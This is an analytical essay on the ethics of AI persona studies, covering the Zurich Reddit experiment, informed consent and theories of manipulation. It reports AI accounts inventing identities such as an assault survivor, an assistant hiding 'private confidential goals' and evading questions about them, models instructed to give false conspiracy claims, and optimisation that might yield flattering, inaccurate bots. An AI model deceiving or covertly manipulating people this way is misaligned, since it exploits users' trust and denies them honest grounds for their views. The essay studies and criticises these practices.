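It's not certain which participants were human. Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the AI accounts may have persuaded other bots. The Atlantic notes that some commenters counted as human may have used AI to improve their arguments. If so, the measured persuasion rate for humans could be too high, and the AI's real lead could be larger.

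The researchers report that the results held across topics and after they accounted for how quickly a comment appeared. But a delta only shows that a poster publicly acknowledged a changed view at the time, and nobody asked the posters a month later whether they still held the new view.

Replies personalised by profiling people beat the generic ones by 1.2 percentage points. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable advantage. The community-aligned replies did worst, even though the researchers had trained the model on successful human comments. However, Claude and Llama helped to write the replies in the other two conditions but not in this one, so imitating the forum's style may not be the reason.

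The researchers never varied whether a comment claimed an identity, which is the study's biggest gap as evidence about personas. They could have randomly assigned some replies to argue without a personal story. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the deltas whether posing as a survivor or a Black man persuaded anyone who would not have accepted the same argument from an account with no stated identity.

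### What the released comments contain

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, looking for identity claims and ways the accounts tried to sound credible.

| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Adopted an identity | 42.9% |
| Targeted an identity | 46.1% |
| Did either or both | 67.2% |
| Claimed personal experience | 64.7% |
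| Cited outside sources, such as studies or laws | 74.8% |
| Claimed formal qualifications | 3.9% |
| Disagreed or corrected | 93.3% |
| Conceded or partly agreed | 72.6% |

The invented assault survivor was an extreme example of the personal claims the accounts regularly made. They claimed personal experience in more comments than they adopted an identity, because someone can claim to have seen something happen without claiming to be anyone in particular. They rarely claimed formal qualifications and relied much more on supposed experience.

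According to earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority, and those that do rely more on experience than on outside sources. People also agree about as often as they disagree. The AI accounts claimed authority in nearly every comment, cited outside sources more often than experience, and disagreed more than they agreed. Because the human comments came from other studies and different discussions, differences in topic or coding may explain some of the contrast.

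The identity figures are also less precise than they look. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3, for the coding. For identity, they checked 50 comments it had marked and 50 it had not, and found no systematic errors. They tested the coding of reasoning errors much more thoroughly, with two human annotators and 400 examples.

"Targeting" is the least reliable category. Jaidka and Ahmed define it as a reference to the other person's characteristics, but their published examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The 46.1% therefore includes comments that did not exploit what the AI had guessed about the author. "Adopting" an identity is also broad, because it covers being a lawyer or a veteran as well as belonging to an ethnic group.

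Jaidka and Ahmed argue that the comments encouraged faulty reasoning. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but they found it in 24.4% of comments, making it only the fifth most common of the eight errors they coded. They have better evidence for reliance on vivid examples, which they found in 43.8% of comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed established that false identities were common, but not that they were effective. They did not test whether comments with an invented identity earned more deltas, and the archive doesn't record which condition produced each comment.

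### The dispute over secrecy

The researchers argue in their defence that malicious operators don't ask for consent. People who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than usual, and many are paid to take part. To defend themselves against covert AI, platforms need to know how well it works on people who suspect nothing. The researchers also chose a forum where people ask to have their views challenged, and they disclosed the experiment themselves. Their position has some basis, since research ethics allows some studies without prior consent.

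The moderators replied that the study was unnecessary. OpenAI had already tested its models with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it. That method can show how persuasive people find an argument, but not what happens when a covert account joins a live debate, so the moderators' claim that the Zurich research "demonstrates nothing new" goes too far.

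But the experiment was also poorly designed to answer the question that supposedly justified it. No group knew it was talking to an AI, so the researchers could not measure the effect of secrecy. Studies with consent can partly answer the question. In the contest between AI and expert debaters, for example, people agreed to take part without knowing whether their partner was human.

The draft's finding that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments is weaker evidence of successful disguise than it seems. MacGregor had identified one of the accounts as a bot before he became a moderator, but he took it for part of a foreign influence campaign and didn't report it. Reddit stopped most of the accounts within two weeks. The moderators had to reassure users that a forum rule didn't prevent them from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement, so the rule may have discouraged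 people from voicing suspicions earlier.

The researchers called their activity negligible, at 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments. That is fair for the forum as a whole, but each comment answered a particular person who had asked for a reply. Someone who had confided a view on sexual violence could receive a made-up personal disclosure in return, however many other comments the forum had that day.

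The people who posted had invited counter-arguments from other people, but that did not mean they agreed to everything the researchers did, such as compiling profiles of them. The moderators also say that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator says the experiment differed from the many studies the forum has helped with because the researchers manipulated members instead of only observing them.

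The researchers considered prior consent impractical, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. But a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would have required the moderators' authorisation. She concedes she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim.

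The two sides also disagree about what counts as harm. The researchers and the university looked mainly for harm to individuals and judged the risk minimal, partly because similar comments appear online every day. The moderators argued that such an experiment harms the community even if no single user is traumatised. A forum for changing minds depends on people believing that other members mean what they say. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Nobody appears to have measured whether members have since become less willing to post or to believe each other's stories.

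## What does informed consent require in studies with AI personas?

Participants should know that they are in a study, agree to it freely, and learn beforehand anything that could reasonably change their decision. Researchers may sometimes hide that a speaker is an AI, or what it is meant to achieve, but only if the study requires it and the risk is small. They should tell participants the truth afterwards. In most persona experiments, researchers get consent but still hide something, and what they hide varies widely.

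### The principles behind consent

In the United States, discussions of informed consent usually start with the Belmont Report of 1979. A national commission wrote it after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission based informed consent on respect for persons, the principle that people should decide for themselves what happens to them. Participants have to receive the information a reasonable volunteer would want, understand it and agree without pressure.

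The commission accepted that researchers can't tell participants everything in some studies. They may withhold information if the research truly requires it, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing. They should still answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The commission also warned against confusing disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the researcher.

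US federal regulations apply these principles to government-funded research, and many universities follow them more widely. An ethics board can waive consent or alter what participants have to be told. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions from the 2009 text:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
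- The waiver or alteration does not harm participants' rights and welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A later revision added that researchers who want to use identifiable private information without consent must show that anonymous data would not do.

Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in routine tests. Online research can meet this standard easily because people encounter lies and bots online every day. The condition about rights is stricter, since a researcher can wrong someone by lying to them even if the lie causes no measurable harm.

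The same revision exempted some brief, harmless experiments with adults from most of the rules. If such an experiment involves deception, participants must first be told that they will be unaware of or misled about its nature or purpose, and must agree to take part on those terms.

The version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code that took effect in 2017 allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no method without deception would work. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They should explain any deception as soon as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. Kleinert and colleagues emailed participants two weeks after data collection ended, which was late by the code's standard, though the code does not bind researchers in Germany.

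### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute about consent online is over an experiment Facebook ran for a week in January 2012. It changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. The largest effect size was *d* = 0.02.

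The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. But Facebook hadn't told users about the experiment or let them opt out, and it added research to the policy's listed uses only months later. Cornell University, where Hancock taught, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent. Sen and colleagues share that concern, writing that using a platform does not amount to meaningful agreement to take part in research.

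The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that an ethics board could properly have approved the Facebook study with an altered form of consent, because the risk was low and Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw. That argument is plausible, but no independent board decided whether the experiment met the conditions for altering consent, and Facebook did not debrief the users.

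A persona is harder to excuse on these grounds because it gives people false information about who is talking to them, whereas Facebook withheld real posts by friends. US rules did not apply to the Reddit experiment, but their conditions for waiving consent would have been hard to meet. Researchers can study undisclosed AI with people who have agreed to take part, so a complete waiver was probably unnecessary. The team also profiled users and left the moderators to tell the forum what had happened.

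### What participants knew in six studies

| Study | What participants were told | What researchers hid or misstated |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic contact (Lira Luttges and colleagues) | They would talk with a chatbot speaking for the other party | The hope that they would feel warmer toward that party |
| Fast Friends (Kleinert and colleagues) | Their partner was a human or, in the second experiment, an AI for some | The label was false for many, and nobody had a live partner |
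| Contest with human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | They would discuss an issue with a partner | Whether the partner was a human or an AI |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Their partner was an AI, and information in the study might be inaccurate | The AI's instruction to mislead some of them |
| Eight weeks with an assistant (Velez and colleagues) | The study's length, pay and set-up, and that they might meet persuasive information | The topic, the direction and the assistant's secret instruction |
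| Reddit experiment | Nothing | The study itself, the AI and the invented identities |

Participants gave informed consent in the first five studies, but the studies' practices differed greatly. Hackenburg and colleagues told participants nothing about the partner, while Kleinert and colleagues made false statements about it. People who are told nothing can still wonder about their partner. In the contest with experts, an attentive participant might well have become suspicious when a partner produced nearly 300 words in less than a second.

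The deception in the Fast Friends experiments went beyond the labels. Even participants who read a real student's memories saw them under a name, home and field of study that an AI had made up. This kept the comparison between humans and AI fair, but nobody received a wholly true account of their partner.

Costello and colleagues were open about using AI and warned participants that information "might not be accurate." This was better than no warning, but they did not disclose the intention to deceive. Someone who reads such a warning probably expects a few mistakes. In the fourth experiment, 88.6% of the claims that one model made in support of conspiracy theories were false.

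Lira Luttges and colleagues probably hid the least, but their first prompt did not stop the chatbot from claiming to be human if someone asked. Participants in the middle of a chat are more likely to ask the chatbot than the researchers. The revised prompt, which made the chatbot admit it was a bot, comes much closer to the Belmont Report's advice on direct questions.

### Whether honesty would spoil the result

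The standard defence of secrecy is that people behave differently once they know what is happening. The strength of this defence depends on what they would know.

People can still be persuaded after a general warning. Costello and colleagues warned participants about inaccuracy, and GPT-4o still made them clearly more confident in a conspiracy theory when it was allowed to invent evidence. Velez and colleagues warned participants about persuasion, and a single open conversation still moved their opinions substantially. Neither team compared warned participants with unwarned ones, so the warnings may have weakened the effects. Velez and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. But a somewhat smaller effect would not ruin an experiment.

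Telling people that a persona is an AI can change the result. In the Fast Friends experiments, people felt less close to a partner labelled as AI, and in the vaccine debates run by Ballot and colleagues, the label roughly halved the effect. This is a reason to hide the label only if the study aims to learn what a disguised AI can do. Someone who plans to offer a labelled refugee persona to schools needs to know how well a labelled persona works, so hiding the label in the experiment would give them the wrong answer.

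Even studies of AI that passes as human can often avoid deceiving participants. Participants can agree to talk with a partner who may be a person or an AI, and learn afterwards which it was. This design would not have worked for Kleinert and colleagues, who wanted to know how close people feel to an AI they firmly believe is human, because participants told to expect either would not hold that belief. Their question required a false label, and in such cases an ethics board has to decide whether the answer is worth the deception.

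Velez and colleagues had a good reason to hide their topic. Participants who knew that the assistant would argue about universal basic income (UBI) would have watched for it, so the persuasion would not have been hidden. The secrecy was probably incomplete, because the weekly surveys included a question about UBI among other policies. A careful participant could have guessed the topic, though perhaps not the assistant's role.

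Consent may distort results more by changing who takes part. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the others probably ignored an unexpected email or did not want months of tasks, and probably only some objected to the research itself. But Republicans were underrepresented, making up 31% of registered voters in the three states and only 16% of the people assigned to an assistant.

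Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among participants, but it can't show how everyone else would respond. This is a problem for research on prejudice because the people who most avoid an outgroup may also avoid studies about it. A covert experiment on a forum reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, since people choose to join forums too.

### Whether broad consent is informed enough

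Velez and colleagues used partial disclosure. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter attempts to persuade them, but did not know the topic or which side the assistant would take. Yale and Columbia both deemed the study exempt, but that decision concerned how much review the federal rules required and does not establish that participants knew enough to give informed consent.

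There is a good case for what they did. UBI is not a distressing subject, the arguments were a sentence or two long, and naming the topic would have defeated the study's purpose. The researchers also set up instant alerts so they could respond to sensitive or unsafe conversations.

However, participants used the assistant in their everyday lives for twelve weeks. Those who already used AI could upload a file of their preferences and past instructions from another chatbot, and the researchers could view the conversations on a dashboard. A reasonable volunteer might want to know that the instructions for the assistant helping with their job search or family budget included a section headed "Private confidential goals".

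In an unplanned analysis, the assistant's default model, DeepSeek V3.2, kept its instructions confidential when asked about them in simulated conversations. That suited the experiment, but it meant that a suspicious participant who asked the assistant directly could have received a misleading answer.

The weakest part of the consent is the phrase "persuasive information", which could equally describe a news article or a campaign advertisement. The researchers could have kept the topic and direction hidden while telling participants that the assistant itself might try to change their minds about one subject, which they would learn at the end. If the researchers feared that this wording would put people on guard, they could have given it to a random half of the participants and measured the difference.

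Researchers can also check beforehand whether broad consent is enough. They can describe the full design, including what participants won't be told, to a separate group from the same population and ask whether they would have joined. If a large share say no, the actual participants would be agreeing only because they don't know the full design.

Broad consent is less suitable for many persona studies because the topic itself can harm participants. Someone who has survived an assault may not want to come across a simulated survivor without warning, and a refugee may not want to hear an invented account of a massacre. Under the Belmont Report, researchers may not hide risks that are more than minimal. They could still conceal which attitude they hope to change, but they would have to name the topic.

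### What debriefing can and cannot undo

Debriefing works best when researchers can point to a particular false claim. Costello and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o rebut the false claims from each conversation. Participants first had to confirm that they understood they had probably been exposed to such claims.

The debriefing more than reversed the change in belief, at least for a few minutes. But after it, the researchers measured only belief in the theory the participant had discussed. In an exploratory analysis, they found that arguing for one theory also raised belief in others that had not come up. In the first experiment, trust in AI also rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody knows whether the debriefing undid those changes.

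Earlier research on debriefing gives reasons for both worry and hope. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. After learning that the feedback was false, students who had been told they did well still rated their own ability higher than those who had been told they did badly. Explaining to students how such impressions persist helped to correct them. Greene and Murphy (2023) recontacted 1,547 people a week after a study that used fake news stories about COVID-19, and found that a detailed debriefing had reduced participants' belief in the fake stories they had seen.

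Those studies concern false beliefs, but a change of attitude is different. Suppose someone feels warmer toward refugees after talking with a persona and then learns that its story was invented. They can discard the story, but there is no correct amount of warmth for the researchers to restore. During the conversation, they may also have thought of their own reasons for feeling warmer, and learning that the story was invented doesn't make those reasons false.

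A forceful correction during debriefing could become a second round of persuasion. Few people would object if debriefing left participants less confident in a conspiracy theory than when they arrived, since most of the theories were false. Leaving them with less sympathy for refugees or less support for UBI than they came with would be harder to defend. In such cases, researchers can explain what they did, correct any false claims, present the other side fairly and let participants make up their own minds.

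There is even less evidence on whether felt closeness survives learning that the partner was an AI. Kleinert and colleagues measured closeness before they revealed the deception, and nobody seems to have measured it afterwards. Their second experiment suggests that some of it might survive, because people grew closer even to partners they believed were AI, but believing this from the start is different from finding out later. Some people might not mind, while others might feel foolish for having confided in a machine and trust the next stranger less. Participants would still remember what they had confided even if researchers deleted it at their request.

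Debriefing also has to reach people, which is easy when a survey company can contact every participant. It is harder on a public forum, where some users will have deleted their accounts and many readers will never have posted. Sen and colleagues recommend strict limits on exposure when researchers can't follow up. This seems right, because researchers can't later repair harm to people they can't find.

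### People who never agreed to take part

Individual consent does not cover everyone a study can affect. Sen and colleagues approach this problem through what they call social challenge studies, which deliberately expose people or communities to a risk, such as deception or misinformation, to learn from it. The name comes from medical challenge trials, in which healthy volunteers agree to be infected with a disease. Doctors in these trials control the dose, watch the volunteers closely and isolate them while they are infectious.

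The comparison is useful because it makes researchers plan for effects that might spread beyond the study. Even a survey can spread the beliefs it is supposed to measure. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which asking people whether they agreed with conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered an alternative explanation next to each theory. A persona study could likewise give participants a caricature of a group, which they then repeat to friends who never consented to take part.

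The comparison with medical challenge trials also has limits. A laboratory can measure a dose of virus, but it is hard to say how many invented confessions a participant can safely be exposed to. Researchers also cannot isolate participants in persona studies. And people in a challenge trial always know they are in one. Sen and colleagues are more permissive, accepting that approval from a platform or its moderators may have to suffice when individual consent is impossible.

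Another of their cases shows how a community can be harmed even when no individual is the target. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used free operating system, to see whether they would notice. The researchers did not tell the maintainers it was an experiment. The experiment tested a real weakness, but it exploited the trust the project depends on, much as the Reddit experiment did.

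Security researchers also deceive people when they set up honeypots, which are computers designed to attract hackers so that researchers can study them. Sen and colleagues think that consent can be waived for such research if the risk is low and the public benefits. The researchers who ran the Reddit experiment also argued that their work helped defend people against malicious actors. But unlike honeypots, which deceive attackers, the Reddit accounts deceived the people the research was supposed to protect.

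For communities, Sen and colleagues recommend consultation before a study begins. Researchers would explain the aims and risks to people likely to be affected, listen to their objections and change the design where necessary. When a study can't offer the usual protections, they would also have to:

- justify the deception to an oversight board and show that no less harmful method would work;
- keep the exposure as rare, short and emotionally mild as possible;
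- debrief participants where they can and let them withdraw their data;
- get permission from the platform, its administrators or its moderators if individual consent is impossible;
- be open about the methods and their limits.

Consulting a forum's moderators is useful because they know its customs and can veto a bad idea. But it does not replace consent from the members, who did not choose the moderators to accept risks on their behalf. Sen and colleagues therefore treat permission from a representative as one layer of protection, alongside public notice and a way to opt out. In a forum, researchers could pin a notice that some accounts will be AI during a certain month and let members exclude themselves, while still concealing which accounts those are.

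It is often unclear who belongs to the community. A study with a simulated Muslim on a football forum affects both the forum's members and Muslims who have never visited it. The moderators could explain the forum's customs, but they would have no standing to approve the portrayal of Muslims. Researchers would need to consult both groups, which might disagree.

Experiments on political opinion can also affect people who don't take part. The American Political Science Association's 2020 guidance asks researchers to consider how their studies affect political processes as well as participants. Velez and colleagues ran their experiment on registered voters in the months before the 2026 midterm elections. It could hardly have changed a result, because the hidden group had 1,422 people and the subject received little attention from politicians. The same design with a million users and a named candidate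 would need more than the users' consent, because the election result would affect everyone else too.

Consent problems can also continue after a study ends. Jaidka and Ahmed did not need an ethics review to analyse the archive of Reddit comments, because machines had written the comments. But the Zurich team had tailored some of them to particular people, who never agreed to the experiment or to later research on what the accounts wrote to them.

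Formal guidance has developed slowly. After the Reddit experiment, the University of Zurich promised stricter review and coordination with online communities. The most detailed proposal since then seems to come from Sen and colleagues, who offer it as a starting point for discussion, not a set of rules. They point out that many ethics boards lack the technical knowledge to judge online experiments. A board that has never seen a persona in conversation could approve a short, harmless-looking prompt without realising that the model will invent a childhood, a trauma or a dead relative. Board members could find this out with little effort by reading a few dozen test conversations before approving the study.

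## When does building empathy become covert persuasion?

Building empathy becomes covert persuasion when the builder hides what is going on, even if the purpose is kind. A chatbot that openly plays a refugee can still be covert if its users don't know that the builder wants to make them more sympathetic to refugees. It is harder to say when covert persuasion is also manipulation, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Most distinguish it from coercion, which leaves people no acceptable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which gives them reasons to weigh. Much of what a likeable persona does is neither coercion nor rational persuasion.

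### Hiding the influence or bypassing reason

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They give the example of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade fine martinis in front of this person are tempting them, not manipulating them, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing. Now suppose other friends hear that the drinker is planning an evening of drinking, and share articles online about alcohol and weight gain, knowing the drinker will see them. The drinker stays sober and agrees that this is the better choice. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation, because the friends secretly steered the decision.

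An influence can be open even if people don't know exactly how it works. Most smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. So it matters whether users' reasonable guesses about who built a persona, and why, are correct.

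The usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation is hidden influence are guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. They seem manipulative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that they are hard not to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip nobody could resist is coercion, while someone who could resist but gives in has merely acted on bad reasons. Few people who have given in to a guilt trip would accept either description. In a variant by the philosopher Radim Belohrad, the manipulator hides the intention, but not necessarily the influence. This covers a persona that talks openly about its party but conceals that it is meant to change how people feel, though it still leaves out a teenager who nags for a phone without hiding anything.

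On another view, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) rejects this view with the case of a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture so that religious conservatives will see him as one of them. The voters reason normally, since they want a candidate who shares their faith and this one seems to. He manipulates them by relying on their reasoning. An AI persona that falsely claims to belong to a group can manipulate people in the same way.

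One could answer that the candidate subverts the voters' reasoning even if he doesn't bypass it. Gorin therefore adds another case, in which Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit Jacques's money, gives him the best available arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques does. James exploits no bias and doesn't cloud Jacques's thinking. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good arguments.

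Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) offers a looser definition, in which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, which suits conversations that mix argument with charm. Susser and colleagues object that deciding what is sufficient requires a moral judgement. If tricking a kidnapper is justified, the trick would seem to have engaged his reason sufficiently, and so wouldn't be manipulation. Sunstein says that "sufficiently" refers to how much people deliberate, not to whether the influence is justified, but he intentionally leaves open how much deliberation is enough.

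### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person: beliefs, desires and emotions. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions fit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person away from these ideals.

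Whether influence is manipulative therefore doesn't depend on the method alone. Noggle doesn't consider it manipulation to stir a listener's emotions by vividly describing starving children in Rwanda, if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering the weight it deserves. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does manipulate Othello when he inflames his jealousy over an affair that Iago knows never happened. Noggle's account is the most favourable to someone who builds a persona to reduce prejudice, because it allows emotional influence in the right direction.

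Noggle judges the ideal by what the influencer believes, just as a lie depends on what the speaker believes. This has the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate anyone. Noggle accepts this and adds that the sincere racist's influence might be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be racist. Nagging is also a counterexample to his account, since a worn-down parent may give in without any false belief or unsuitable emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle widened the account in 2025 to cover pressure that leads people to act against their own better judgement.

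An account based on intentions is hard to apply to AI, because a chatbot may make a misleading appeal that nobody planned. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid the problem by classifying what the model produces. Both of their categories cover outputs that are likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour:

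- Rationally persuasive outputs do so by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulative outputs do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

Many conversations contain both rational persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame a client about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. If someone uses sound reasons to persuade a babysitter to serve a nutritious meal, and neither knows that the child is allergic to it, the process is respectful but the outcome is bad. When a persona lies to make people kinder, the process is harmful even if the outcome is good.

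### Four designs compared

The table applies the accounts to four designs. The first three use an AI-labeled chatbot that speaks as a Republican, and its builder believes it is typical of Republicans. The fourth is an online account that seems human and describes a trauma nobody suffered.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Leading astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bot that the user chooses to consult | No, if the user knows its aim | No | No |
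| Labelled bot that doesn't state its aim of reducing prejudice | Yes, unless users would guess the aim | Mostly no | No, if the builder thinks the extra warmth is deserved |
| Same bot, placed by default in a news or social media app | Yes, and the aim is harder to guess | Partly, because inertia starts the conversation | No, on the same condition |
| Unlabelled persona with an invented trauma | Yes | No on the strict version, probably yes on Sunstein's | Yes |

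A user who picks the labelled bot and knows that it exists to reduce hostility can treat it like any other advocate, but the builder has to describe it accurately. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked for personas with humour and self-criticism. If a builder gives a persona these traits and presents it as typical, knowing that real partisans are less charming, the builder is trying to create a false belief. By Noggle's standard that is manipulation, even though the user chose the conversation.

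The accounts disagree most clearly about the bot that doesn't state its aim. Users can examine everything it tells them, so it hardly bypasses their reason. If the builder believes Democrats dislike Republicans more than the facts justify, on Noggle's account the builder is guiding Democrats towards a more fitting emotion. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition also gives no reason to object if the bot sticks to accurate, relevant facts, because the definition doesn't cover hidden aims. On Susser and colleagues' account, however, the bot manipulates users if they think it is only there to inform them.

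The hidden-influence account gives the better answer. One sentence on the screen would be enough to tell users the bot's aim, and knowing it would give them a reason to ask what the bot is leaving out. Stating the aim might weaken the effect, but open persuasion can still work well, as it did in the experiment on universal basic income.

### The proposal to put personas in apps

Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest embedding synthetic contact in news apps, social media platforms and civic engagement tools, where it could reach millions of partisans who are "online, often alone, and unwilling to enter a room with the other side". This is an advantage, because people who avoid the other side are unlikely to look for a tool that simulates it. It is also the main ethical difficulty, because they haven't asked for the conversation.

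The answer depends heavily on how the conversation starts. When users have to press a clearly worded button to open a bot, they come close to choosing to consult it. If it opens by default, many people will talk to it just because it is there. An article on nudges in The New Republic explains that defaults work because people put off decisions and because a default looks like advice. For decisions that need careful thought, the article recommends making people choose for themselves. An app could do this by asking users whether they want the conversation and telling them what it is for.

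Comparing the default to other well-meant defaults doesn't quite justify it. One of Sunstein's test cases is a city that makes clean energy the standard option and lets customers opt out to save money. Customers who regret the default can look at their bills and switch. Someone whose feelings about Republicans have changed has no comparable record to check and may not notice the change.

The other difficulty is that an app would probably have to repeat the conversations to have a lasting effect, as Lira Luttges and colleagues recognise, because most of the warmth disappeared within a week. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prolonged interaction lets an AI persuade people in steps too small to notice, and that there are too many conversations for humans to review. An app may also know which users are most hostile and what moves them. Susser and colleagues consider manipulation more worrying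 the more closely it targets an individual's weaknesses.

A company might then let software find whichever version of the bot raises warmth most. The encyclopedia points out that such a system can settle on tactics that people would call manipulation if a human chose them. Since simulated opponents who always agree raise warmth more than those who disagree, the company could end up with a flattering and inaccurate bot that nobody planned. On Noggle's account, the company would have manipulated no one. Michael Klenk's alternative account, which the encyclopedia also describes, fits this case better. It holds that people manipulate when they don't care whether their influence gives others good reasons to change.

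### The unlabelled survivor

On the strict bypassing account, manipulation has to bypass reason. A reader who believes a persona's testimony about an invented trauma and changes their mind is reasoning well from a false premise, so on this account they haven't been manipulated. This strange result is a good argument against the strict account, but it does little to defend the persona. On the other accounts, the persona is clearly manipulative, because its builder hides who is speaking and makes a factual claim that they know to be false.

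Sunstein suggests that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation, which makes it a useful practical test. A Democrat might not mind learning that the Republican bot's builder hoped to improve their opinion of Republicans. Someone on Reddit who replied to the invented abuse survivor with a painful memory of their own would have far more reason to feel betrayed.

### Whether a good aim excuses the method

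People who build covert personas to reduce prejudice can argue that the benefit justifies a little concealment. The friends who secretly posted articles about alcohol also had a good aim, but Susser and colleagues still classify what they did as manipulation. The researchers accept that manipulation may be justified, for instance to save a kidnapping victim, but insist that it does real harm that must be weighed against the benefits.

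On that view, a builder should at least prefer an honest method if one is available. The encyclopedia makes the same point about an interrogator who needs to find a terrorist's bomb. Manipulating the terrorist may be right, but it would be better to get the answer without manipulation. Someone who wants to reduce prejudice faces no such emergency and has honest alternatives, including labelled personas and chatbots without a persona.

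Sunstein is more permissive if only people's welfare counts, because he then sees the rule against manipulation as a good rule of thumb that can fail when the manipulator is well informed and truly cares about the person being influenced. Reducing prejudice doesn't fit this exception well, because it usually benefits other people most. When a user becomes less hostile to refugees, for example, a refugee gains more than the user does. Preventing harm to others may be a stronger justification than secretly improving someone's own life, but the others have to really benefit, and a refugee gains little from warmth that fades in a week.

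A good test of the defence is to keep the method and reverse the attitude. An account might pose as a refugee and tell an invented story about fellow refugees cheating an aid agency, because its builder sincerely believes that the country admits too many people and that the public is too trusting. Most people who would tolerate the sympathetic version would condemn this one. If their objection is that it deceives readers, it applies equally to the sympathetic version. If they object only to the aim, they are allowing people with the right opinions to deceive everyone else, and both builders believe their opinions are right.

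The test gives an equally uncomfortable result for the labelled bot with an unstated aim. On Noggle's account, a builder who sincerely thinks Democrats are too hostile to Republicans doesn't manipulate them by keeping quiet about the aim of making them warmer. The same is true of a builder who sincerely thinks Democrats are too friendly and wants to make them colder. Many people would want to know the second bot's aim before talking to it, which is a reason to disclose the first bot's aim as well.

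The best reply is that correcting a false belief differs from creating one. The simulated Republican, though too extreme, moved Democrats' beliefs about Republicans closer to the truth. A persona built to push Democrats the other way would have had to mislead them, so the method would have changed along with the attitude. This difference is rightly fundamental to both Noggle's account and El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions.

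But the reply covers only beliefs, whereas most of these studies aim to make people feel warmer towards a group, and no survey can establish how warmly a Democrat ought to feel about Republicans. A Democrat could know exactly what Republicans think about the environment and dislike them for it. The reply also doesn't excuse inventing a survivor. Readers may form a true general belief, such as that women sometimes abuse boys, but they hold it because of an event that never happened and may well drop it once they learn the story was made up.

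A builder who defends a persona bot as a way to correct false beliefs should also let it make corrections that leave people feeling colder toward the group. On some issues, a party's members may hold harsher views than their opponents imagine. A builder who wants to correct beliefs would let the bot report those views, while one who mainly wants warmth would steer it to another subject. Accuracy is the strongest defence of trying to build empathy, and it is also a reason to disclose that aim, since a builder whose bot corrects errors in both directions has little reason to hide it.

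### Real suffering and an invented speaker

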